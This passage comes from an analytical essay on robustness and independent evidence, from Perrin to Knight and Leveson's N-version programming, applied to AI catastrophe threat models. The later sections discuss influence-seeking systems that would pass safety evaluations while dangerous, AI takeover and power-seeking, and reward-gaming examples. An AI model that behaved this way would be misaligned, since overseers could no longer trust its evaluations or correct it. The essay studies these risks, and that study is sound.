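*Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* criticizes philosophers who cite Perrin for seldom saying more than that the agreement would otherwise be an improbable coincidence. William Wimsatt, who wrote an influential account of robustness in 1981, tried to say how much agreement helps. If n methods fail independently, and each has a probability p of misleading people, the chance that all of them mislead is pⁿ. For three methods that each mislead 20% of the time, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest step, but on Wimsatt's account a set of separate arguments is at least as strong as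 the best of them.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), objects that scientists often learn a lot from methods that are far from independent. When Brown first saw pollen grains jittering in water in 1827, he wondered whether the cause lay in the pollen. He tried pollen from other plants, then inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they all moved too. These experiments had so much in common that a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled them all. The experiments with minerals were still an advance, because they ruled out the idea that a living force was moving the grains.

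For Schupbach, then, a new method helps when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. The favoured hypothesis must predict that the new method will produce the same result, and the rival must predict that it won't. How much support the favoured hypothesis gains depends largely on how plausible the rival was beforehand.

Invented figures for Brown's case show the difference this makes. Suppose that, after the first pollen experiments, someone gives a 30% probability to movements within the liquid, 50% to a living force and 20% to something else. Minerals would certainly jitter on the first hypothesis, would not on the second and, we can assume, would have a 50% chance of jittering on the third. If they jitter, the probability of movements within the liquid rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0 + 0.1), or 75%. If Brown had tested another kind of pollen instead, it would also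 have jittered on the living-force hypothesis. With the other figures unchanged, the probability would have risen only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 33%.

A new method can also count against a result. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists called the mesosome. When they prepared their samples differently, the structure looked different or disappeared, and they concluded that the preparation had created it.

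Schupbach applies the same account to theoretical models. Several simple models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both will leave more prey and fewer predators. Each model leaves out something true of real animals, such as the ability of prey to hide. If a biologist adds hiding to the model and the result still holds, the result did not depend on leaving hiding out. The biologist Richard Levins described the hope behind this practice as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when applied to models. One difficulty is that agreement among models can show that a conclusion doesn't depend on a particular simplification, but not that the assumptions they all share are true.

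Threat models are more like the predator and prey models than like Perrin's experiments, and Schupbach's test suits them well. Suppose a critic suspects that people fear AI only because they assume it will have alien goals. If that were right, someone who dropped the assumption should find little left to worry about. But the danger of biological weapons that Amodei describes doesn't depend on that assumption, and neither does the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. To the extent that those arguments are sound, they rule out the critic's explanation. A second story about a hostile superintelligence, with a different method of escape, would not. None of these threat models rules out the possibility that everyone overestimates how capable AI will become, because they all require very capable AI.

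### Could research on AI have found no serious danger?

Each of Perrin's methods could have produced a different number, but a threat model cannot produce a finding of "no serious danger", because it is by definition an account of how a catastrophe would happen. Someone who looked for a route to catastrophe and found none would have no threat model to add to the list. Comparing the AI case with Perrin's therefore requires looking at ways of investigating AI, including those that found nothing alarming.

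The comparison also depends on how often an approach leads investigators to conclude that there is danger when there is none. Suppose five independent approaches each have a 50% chance of leading to a conclusion of serious danger even if there is none. All five would then do so about 3% of the time, so their agreement would be meaningful evidence of danger. If the chance were 90% for each approach, all five would wrongly agree about 59% of the time, so their agreement would be very weak evidence.

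Capability tests do well by this standard. In a RAND study published in 2024, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Today's models are far more capable, so the result offers little reassurance now. But because such tests can find no effect, a test that does find one is informative. Even then, it covers only one step in the threat model, and an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a way to avoid being caught.

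Tests of behaviour also have more than one possible result. The system that learned to collect shields could have stopped once there were no monsters, but it kept going, which is evidence of misalignment, although of a harmless kind. The language models in the King's College London simulations could have used nuclear weapons in 5% of crises instead of 95%. This second result is evidence about what AI systems do when they make the decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would make human leaders quicker to launch, which is the danger the RAND specialist described.

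Safety evaluations are harder to interpret if Christiano's 2019 account is right, because a system that seeks influence would try to pass them. Suppose a safe system passes an evaluation 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking a system is 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that only to about 49% after a pass, so by Glymour's rule the evaluation is barely a test. If researchers could design an evaluation that dangerous systems passed only 20% of the time, perhaps by hiding that it was a test or by examining the system's internal workings, a pass would lower the probability to about 17%.

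Abstract arguments can also give a reassuring answer. Under a rule Sotala takes from Shulman, an AI that values living people will cooperate unless it is almost sure of winning. The method of Cappelen and colleagues can give a tiny or a large chance of destruction, depending on the estimates used. But a person supplies those estimates, whereas Perrin had to accept whatever number his experiment produced. If two people get similar answers from such a method, that mainly shows they started with similar judgements. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they based those judgements on tests that could have had a different result.

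A forecast of catastrophe is very hard to refute in time. Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% for the year after his September 2026 statement. Suppose someone gives his figure and a sceptic's figure of 0.1% each a 50% chance of being right. If the year passes safely, her confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only to 49%, because both figures made a safe year very likely.

Forecasts about intermediate steps are more useful. Christiano expects AI systems that take over AI research to speed it up dramatically. If they took over and progress didn't speed up, that would be strong evidence against a rapid intelligence explosion. Similarly, if AI did more and more of the work for a decade while labour kept its present share of national income, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much weaker.

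Someone whose forecast of this kind fails might still keep their main conclusion by moving to another threat model. Most respondents to the August 2020 survey had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario, so they were evidently willing to change their minds about a mechanism. The survey did not cover whether they had also become less worried about AI.

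## What does it take for pieces of evidence to be independent?

Wimsatt's formula for the value of using several methods assumes that the methods fail independently. In everyday speech, witnesses are independent if they haven't talked to each other. Independence in probability theory is a different requirement, and people who have never met may not satisfy it.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a source reports danger 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't. Its report of danger then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2, or 3.

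The ratio multiplies the odds. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of danger has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The report raises the odds to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%.

If a second source with the same record also reports danger, it is tempting to multiply by 3 again. That is correct only if the two reports have conditional independence, which means that once the truth or falsity of the claim is fixed, learning one report tells nothing about the other. With H for the claim and E1 and E2 for the reports, two equations have to hold:

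P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the joint ratio is the product of the separate ratios. Stegenga and Menon (2017) prove in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that if both equations hold and each report supports the claim, the two together support it more than either does alone. If the reports are not independent, the probability of the second has to be conditioned on the first. The general rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions*, amounts to P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1).

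Independent witnesses can still agree most of the time. Suppose two people saw a car hit a cyclist, each is right 90% of the time about whether it was red, and a detective thinks beforehand that red is 50% likely. Once the first witness says "red", the chance that the second will say it rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if the detective already knew from a photograph that the car was red, she would expect the second witness to say "red" 90% of the time, whatever the first had said, because the colour of the car is the only thing that connects the two statements. If both witnesses had seen the car under a street lamp that made white cars look red, the lamp would connect their statements too. Learning that one witness was wrong would then make it more likely that the other had made the same mistake, even if they had never spoken.

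Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) builds on the work of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Fitelson defines two pieces of evidence as independent regarding a claim if neither changes how strongly the other supports it. Whether evidence meets this definition depends on how one measures support, and he argues that reasonable requirements rule out nearly all the usual measures. Measuring support in percentage points, for example, gives unequal values to equally good evidence. Four conditionally independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a 5% probability by 8.6, then 18.5, then 26.6, then 22.3 points. If support is measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, each report adds the same amount.

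### What a small chance of shared bias does

Suppose four sources with this record all report danger. If the reports are conditionally independent, their joint ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. Odds of 1 to 19 become 81 to 19, so a 5% probability rises to 81%.

Now add a 10% chance of a shared bias that would make all four report danger whether or not it was real. They might all have relied on the same faulty data, for example. All four can then report danger either because the bias is present, or because it is absent and each of them reports danger anyway:

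If the danger is real: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁴ = 0.2166

If it is not: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.1014

The ratio falls from 81 to about 2.1, and the 5% probability rises only to about 10%, even though there was a 90% chance before the reports that the sources were unbiased. If there is no danger, four unbiased sources would all raise a false alarm only 0.16% of the time, so a shared bias explains their agreement far better. Someone who has heard all four reports should be 93% sure that the bias is present.

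The next table starts from the same 5% probability and varies the number of sources, all of which report danger.

| Sources | Joint ratio, no shared bias | Probability of danger | Joint ratio, 10% chance of shared bias | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.6% | 2.29 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 32.1% | 3.12 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 58.7% | 2.75 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 81 | 81.0% | 2.14 | 10.1% |
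| 10 | 59,049 | 99.97% | 1.05 | 5.3% |

When sources may share a bias, two unanimous reports of danger are stronger evidence than four, and ten are almost no evidence. An unbiased source misses a real danger 40% of the time, so ten unbiased sources would almost never all report it. If ten sources do agree, they probably share the bias. Once two sources have reported danger, the third will do so with a probability of 69% if the danger is real and 79% if it isn't. Because the third report is more likely when there is no danger, it counts slightly against the danger.

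A dissenting source can make the others more believable. If three sources report danger and the fourth does not, this kind of bias can't be present, because it would have made all four report danger. The ratio is then 3 × 3 × 3 × (0.4 / 0.8), or 13.5, and the probability of danger is 42%, four times as high as when the sources were unanimous. This result depends on the bias being all or nothing. If the bias only made each source somewhat more likely to report danger, a dissenting source would be evidence against it but would not rule it out.

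Improving the sources or adding more can't raise the ratio above 10 while the chance of a shared bias stays at 10%. If the four sources were always right when the bias was absent, they would all report danger whenever the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, which would raise the 5% probability to 34%. Reducing the chance of a shared bias to 1%, with the original four sources, gives a ratio of about 12 and a probability of 39%. Checking four ordinary sources for a shared bias would therefore be more useful than replacing them with perfect ones.

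### When varied evidence supports a claim less

Many philosophers have accepted the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Some claimed to have proved it. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions.

They considered an investigator who doesn't know whether her instruments work. A working instrument always gives the right answer. A broken one gives positive readings at random, with a fixed probability, whatever the truth is. In one of their examples, the investigator starts 50% confident in a hypothesis and tests one of its consequences, which holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one reads positive 20% of the time. Two positive readings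 from a single instrument raise her confidence to 80%, but one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it to 77%.

This happens because the readings are also evidence about whether the instruments work. After one positive reading, the chance that the instrument works rises from 20% to 38%. A broken instrument would give two positive readings only 4% of the time, so a second positive reading from the same instrument raises the chance that it works to 76%. If the second positive reading comes from a different instrument, the chance that at least one of the two works is 67%. One working instrument is enough to establish whether the consequence holds, so the investigator with a single instrument can be more confident.

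Under these assumptions, two instruments do better than one only if

2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1,

where a is the chance that a broken instrument reads positive and r is the chance that an instrument works. In the example the left-hand side is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.28. If each instrument has at least a 50% chance of working, two always do better, so this exception needs instruments that the investigator has good reason to distrust.

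It also depends on unreliable instruments giving random readings, and many do not. A thermometer stuck at 40 degrees will read 40 again tomorrow, and a commentator who sees disaster in everything will see it in the next piece of news. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) therefore treats an unreliable source as one with a constant bias. With Bovens and Hartmann's figures, a first positive reading then raises confidence to 65%. A second from the same instrument adds nothing, because a biased instrument was certain to give the same reading again, but a second from a different instrument raises confidence to 77%. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always do better than one.

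Most real sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. In one of Claveau's examples, the ICARUS experiment could check OPERA's report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the two experiments were only partly independent. When Claveau allowed for such cases, he found that a little more independence sometimes weakened the support for a hypothesis, though only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, attributes this result to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which he shows is inconsistent because its formulas produce a negative probability with some starting figures. Landes's proposed measure removes the problem, although Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain.

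A different exception can arise with sources that are probably reliable. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* distinguishes variety in the sources from variety in the aspects of a hypothesis that they test. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of always giving a positive report, and a 17% chance of never giving one. The hypothesis starts at 50% and predicts two signs, each of which appears 33% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. When the source reports the first sign, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 79%. If the same source then reports the second, the probability drops to 67%. Both signs will seldom appear even if the hypothesis is true, so a source that reports both starts to look biased. The chance that it always gives positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and 67% after the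 second.

If a separate source of the same quality, with no shared reason to be wrong, had reported the second sign, the probability would have risen to 93%. A reader who keeps finding new signs of an AI catastrophe in one author's work is closer to the first case, while a reader who finds them in several authors' work is closer to the second if those authors don't share reasons to be wrong.

These exceptions are fairly uncommon. Claveau and Grenier compared testing two aspects of a hypothesis with testing one aspect twice, over the whole range of possible figures. Testing one aspect twice gave more support in 28% of that range when the reports shared a source, and in 18% when their sources were independent. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

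### Methods that differ and still fail together

Philosophers often call methods independent if they use different materials or rely on different theories, as Perrin's did. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and show that it doesn't guarantee conditional independence.

In their example, a detective has a list of suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla, California. A hair and a blood sample show that the murderer is blond and has type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and multiplying their ratios (1.5 × 1.5) would raise it to 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the correct joint ratio is 0.2 / 0.4 and the probability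 falls to 33%. Although the hair and blood tests have nothing in common, multiplying their ratios gives the wrong answer because the two traits occur together less often among the La Jolla suspects than among the others.

Stegenga and Menon admit that this case is contrived. A more common problem in science is that methods which look different depend on the same doubtful step. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and the effect of an enzyme that breaks down DNA. Critics replied that all six depended on the same purified sample. The chemical tests of the time could have missed protein making up as much as 5% of the sample, and that protein might have transformed the bacteria.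 Avery and his colleagues turned out to be right about DNA, but the shared step made the agreement among their six kinds of evidence weaker support than it appeared.

Two methods can share an assumption and still provide independent evidence, unless there is good reason to doubt that assumption. For example, two microscopes that both depend on the theory of light waves can provide independent evidence about a cell, because that theory is well established.

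It is often hard to tell whether conditional independence holds, particularly when the claim is false. A claim can be false in many ways, and Schupbach points out that some of them could produce all the evidence. The reports then aren't independent even assuming the claim is false, because the first report makes such a rival explanation more likely, which in turn makes the second report more likely. Stegenga and Menon agree that this is a problem for anyone who assumes independence in that case. They still argue that conditional independence, where it holds, is enough to guarantee some extra support, though perhaps less than philosophers have hoped.

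### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers have tried to build safe software by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control flaps on its wings. Swedish railways used two such programs for the area around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the programs disagreed.

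Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted only versions that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

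The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

Shared teaching doesn't explain the excess, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer covered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of such systems made some of these mistakes too.

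Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall, as before, but two versions fail together on one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as independence predicts, even though the programmers have not influenced each other.

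The experiment covered one fairly short program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that writing several versions may bring less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

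The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions all written by one model will probably have more in common than versions written by 27 students at two universities.

The experiment shows that people can work separately and still make the same errors. Researchers who arrive at threat models without consulting one another could do the same, since they all have to predict how systems that do not yet exist would behave and may misjudge the same difficult point. Shared evidence can also lead people to the same error. Jurors who watch the same misleading video may reach the same wrong verdict before they discuss the case. *Independent Opinions* (Spiekermann and Dietrich, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of independence between opinions. Which kind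 applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another.

### Looking for biases that differ

Epidemiologists often can't run an experiment, and each of the alternatives has a known weakness. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) recommends combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated, which is called triangulation. Agreement between such approaches strengthens a conclusion, particularly when the biases would push the results in opposite directions.

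Suppose researchers want to know whether a drink causes heart disease. In one country, the people who drink it also tend to smoke, which would make even a harmless drink look harmful. In another, they tend to be rich and get good medical care, which would hide some of the harm if the drink were harmful. If studies in both countries find more heart disease among the drinkers, smoking could explain the first result, but wealth could not explain the second.

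Suppose the study in the first country would find more disease 90% of the time if the drink is harmful and 60% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The study in the second country would find more disease 50% of the time if the drink is harmful and 5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 10. The second study often misses a real effect, but when it finds one, that is stronger evidence than the same finding from the first. If the studies are conditionally independent, their joint ratio is 15. Two studies like the first would have a joint ratio of just 2.25, and less if they overestimated the harm for the same reason.

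Researchers have to understand each bias to use this method. *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research* (2025) likewise argues for combining studies with different assumptions and unrelated biases, though it accepts that each new study will almost certainly have its own weaknesses. Adding another study or expert is not enough to ensure that the biases are unrelated.

Somebody who makes money from AI has a commercial reason to play down the danger, which would make a warning from them more convincing. But describing a product as dangerously powerful can also attract investors, so unless it is clear which incentive is stronger, it is hard to tell whether their warning should count for more or less than an outsider's.

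## Do the different threat models share the same premises?

A threat model describes what would follow from a set of assumptions. When several threat models lead to the same conclusion, how much their agreement counts depends on which assumptions they share.

### When simplified models agree

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, or make sense of the answer if they did. Biologists therefore use models they know are partly false, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

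Levins's solution was to study one problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. For example, he used three models to study how species adapt to an uncertain environment. One allowed only two distinct habitats, a second allowed a continuous range, and a third added a simple genetic system. All three implied that uncertainty leads species to live in a broader range of conditions.

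He also gave an example of agreement that isn't worth much. Two different sets of equations imply that a species with a higher rate of increase will have a smaller average population. One of them is the standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = r × x × (K − x) / K

Here x is the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. The other set covers many species of predators and prey. Levins traced both results to the same feature, which is that a high r makes a population recover faster from a low point but also crash faster from a high one. Nobody intended the faster crash when they defined r. The result can reverse if outside predators also remove a fixed share p of the population, which then settles at K × (1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, a species with an r of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with an r of 0.5 at 800.

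Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves very little. If one of the models is true and they all imply a result, then the result is true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement doesn't establish anything. Levins accepted that all his models were partly false, so their agreement seemed to establish nothing. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes Orzack and Sober's verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

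Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model which is partly false is also partly true. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs from one to the next. If each combination implies the result R, then

C and (V1 or V2 or V3 ...) implies R.

If the list of variable parts covers every possibility, C implies R by itself. If it covers most of the plausible ones, C usually implies R. Levins described this as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". But he added that agreement gives strong support for R only if we also have good reason to believe C.

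The philosopher Michael Weisberg developed a similar reply in 2006. He argued that modellers should look for the structure that the agreeing models share, then claim that, other things being equal, any system with this structure will show the result. Agreement between the models supports this conditional claim, but modellers need observation to find out whether a particular population has the structure. Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of reasoning can confirm the result. Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, lists Weisberg among those who think it can and Nancy Cartwright among those who do not.

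Suppose, for illustration, that the core has a 40% chance of being true, and that the result has a 60% chance of holding if the core is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The result's overall probability is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 27%. If further models agree and raise the 60% to 95%, the overall probability rises to 41%. If observations instead raise the probability of the core from 40% to 80%, it rises to 49%. Another threat model built on the same premises can raise the 60% figure but not the 40% figure.

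### Twelve models of group selection

Natural selection might favour a trait that harms the individuals who have it if groups with the trait do better than groups without it. By the 1970s, most leading evolutionary theorists thought that this process, called group selection, rarely mattered, and nearly all the mathematical models supported this view. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles in a laboratory. Wimsatt (1981) recounts in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

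Wade reexamined twelve of the models to find out why they had been wrong. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five were common, and all five were unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. For example, many models allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect on selection. Five models made all five assumptions and the rest made at least three, so any two models had at least one in common.

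ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) gives an extreme example of such an assumption. In John Maynard Smith's model of mice living in haystacks, a single fertilised female colonises each haystack. She brings four genes, two of her own and two from her mate, and each gene makes mice either docile or aggressive. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the four was the aggressive type, it would completely replace the docile type by the time the mice left the haystack.

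If 10% of the genes are aggressive at the start, about 66% of haystacks begin with four docile genes. For docility to stay at 90% in the whole population, each of these haystacks must produce 4.7 times as many mice as each of the others. If half the genes in the other haystacks were still docile when the mice left, 2.1 times as many would be enough. Assuming that the other haystacks lose all their docile genes therefore more than doubles the advantage that docile groups need.

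Some of the biologists who built the twelve models were sympathetic to group selection, but they made the same assumptions as the sceptics. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Differences of opinion therefore did not protect the modellers from a common mistake, and they are no better protection for the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement.

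Orzack and Sober cite this case as evidence that nobody can reliably tell real robustness from illusory robustness. Wimsatt draws the opposite conclusion, because Wade did tell them apart. Later theorists also got different answers by changing the assumptions. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) describes biologically realistic conditions in which altruism can spread when it starts out rare, even though group members are only modestly related. But Wade went back to the models only after a surprising experiment. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on an AI takeover, so people have to look for the shared assumptions without a surprising result to prompt them.

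### Several routes to the same collapse

The dispute over the 1972 forecast in *The Limits to Growth* is closer to the AI case, because the book found several routes to one catastrophe. It presented results from World3, a computer model that a team of 17 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people and experts. World3 simulated how population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if growth continued on existing trends, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

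In the standard run, industry ran short of resources, and then population fell. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead, and when they also controlled pollution, food ran short. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes the recurring pattern as overshoot followed by collapse.

Critics thought the pattern came from the structure of the model. *Models of Doom*, by Cole and others at the University of Sussex, objected that World3 left out changes in social values, which could alter the growth trends. Other critics complained that the model made technology too weak and the response to physical limits too slow. The World3 modelers replied that the Sussex group had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems".

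A calculation shows why both sides could think the model supported them. Suppose the world uses 10% of some resource limit and its use grows by 3% a year. It will reach the limit in 78 years. If the limit is ten times as high, it will take 156 years, so even a much higher limit only delays the problem. But if technology also raises the limit by 3% a year, the world never reaches it. Trying many fixed limits would produce collapse every time without testing the most important assumption, which is that the limit is fixed.

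Comparisons with later data partly support the forecast. Graham Turner found that the data fitted a collapse scenario best. Herrington's 2021 paper, *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with four scenarios. Two of them, "business as usual" and "comprehensive technology", showed growth ending within about a decade, but only business as usual led to a clear collapse. Herrington explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* that the scenarios came from the 2004 version of World3, a revision of the 1972 model, so the comparison does not test a fifty-year-old prediction. It also mostly covers the years of growth, when a scenario that ends in collapse can look much like one that ends in a soft landing.

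### What each threat model needs

Applying Levins's method to AI means treating the threat models' premises as candidates for the shared core. The table covers five threat models. It splits misuse into an engineered virus and a permanent dictatorship because they depend on different premises. "Partly" means that the threat model needs a weaker version of the premise, or that the premise makes the catastrophe more likely but isn't essential.

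| Threat model | AI outperforms people at most strategic tasks | Systems pursue goals of their own | Oversight fails | Competition prevents stopping | The loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Many influence-seeking systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered virus | No | No | Yes | Partly | Only if existential |
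| AI-backed dictatorship | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| War | No | No | No | Yes | Only if existential |

If AI never outperforms people at most strategic tasks, both takeover models fail. Gradual loss of control becomes less likely, although AI could still replace many workers without being a good strategist. A dictator would still need human officers and officials, who might refuse orders. The virus and the war remain possible, because making a virus requires AI's help in only one field and a war requires only that leaders believe AI has given somebody an edge.

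Of the six threat models, only the two takeover models require AI systems to pursue goals of their own. Reliable oversight would prevent both takeovers. It would also stop the virus if it covered users as well as AI systems, but it would not stop a dictator who controlled the overseers.

The premise about competition matters more to some threat models than to others. If firms and governments could agree to stop, gradual disempowerment would lose the pressure that drives it, and leaders would have less reason to strike first. A takeover could still happen if nobody noticed the danger in time. The gap between Christiano's two estimates for the next three years, about 50% at full speed and 15% overall, suggests how much may depend on competition.

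Every threat model needs permanence to end in an existential catastrophe, though a virus or a war could be devastating without it.

No other premise has a "yes" in every row, so the threat models don't all depend on one assumption in the way that most of Wade's twelve models depended on a few. But some overlap heavily. The two takeover models have identical rows and differ mainly in how many systems there are and how quickly they act. Someone who moves from one to the other has not found a new reason for concern about AI's goals.

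Counting arguments instead of threat models can hide the premises they share. In 2024 the research project AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and warned that they often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. One is based on a comparison of AI to a second intelligent species. Two others are that people will lose control because they are less able than AI, or because they are slower. All three depend on AI outperforming people. The list also includes expert opinion, but the other nine arguments may have persuaded some of those experts.

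The more threat models share a premise, the more a discovery about that premise should change someone's estimate of the total risk. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI systems will seek power, a 20% chance that this leads to catastrophe if they do, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by all other routes. Her total is 20%, ignoring the chance of catastrophe by more than one route. It would fall to 10% if she learned that AI systems would not seek power, and rise to 30% if she learned that they would. Now suppose instead that all her threat models required power-seeking, and that she reached 20% by giving a 40% chance of catastrophe if it occurred. The same discoveries would then change her total to zero or 40%.

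### Would AI systems seek power?

Only the takeover models depend on AI systems having goals of their own, but much of the concern is about takeover. In the August 2020 survey, the median respondent gave half of the probability to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control. The usual argument for the premise is instrumental convergence, which has drawn sustained criticism.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines Carlsmith's version of the argument. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act on plans, and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In his argument, some misaligned systems will seek power over people on a growing scale until humanity as a whole is disempowered, which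 will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad traces two of these steps, that alignment is difficult and that misaligned systems will seek power, to instrumental convergence.

He thinks the term covers three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many kinds of agent would pursue power.
- Many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

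Carlsmith's argument requires agents that are willing to disempower humanity, and showing that power is useful to them isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but care too much about people to take it from them.

It is also not enough to show that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, because by the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of misalignment that would lead a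 system to disempower humanity.

He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that language models understand what people value, and it counts against older stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, since a system pursuing influence would give the same answer.

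### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who defined the power an agent has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

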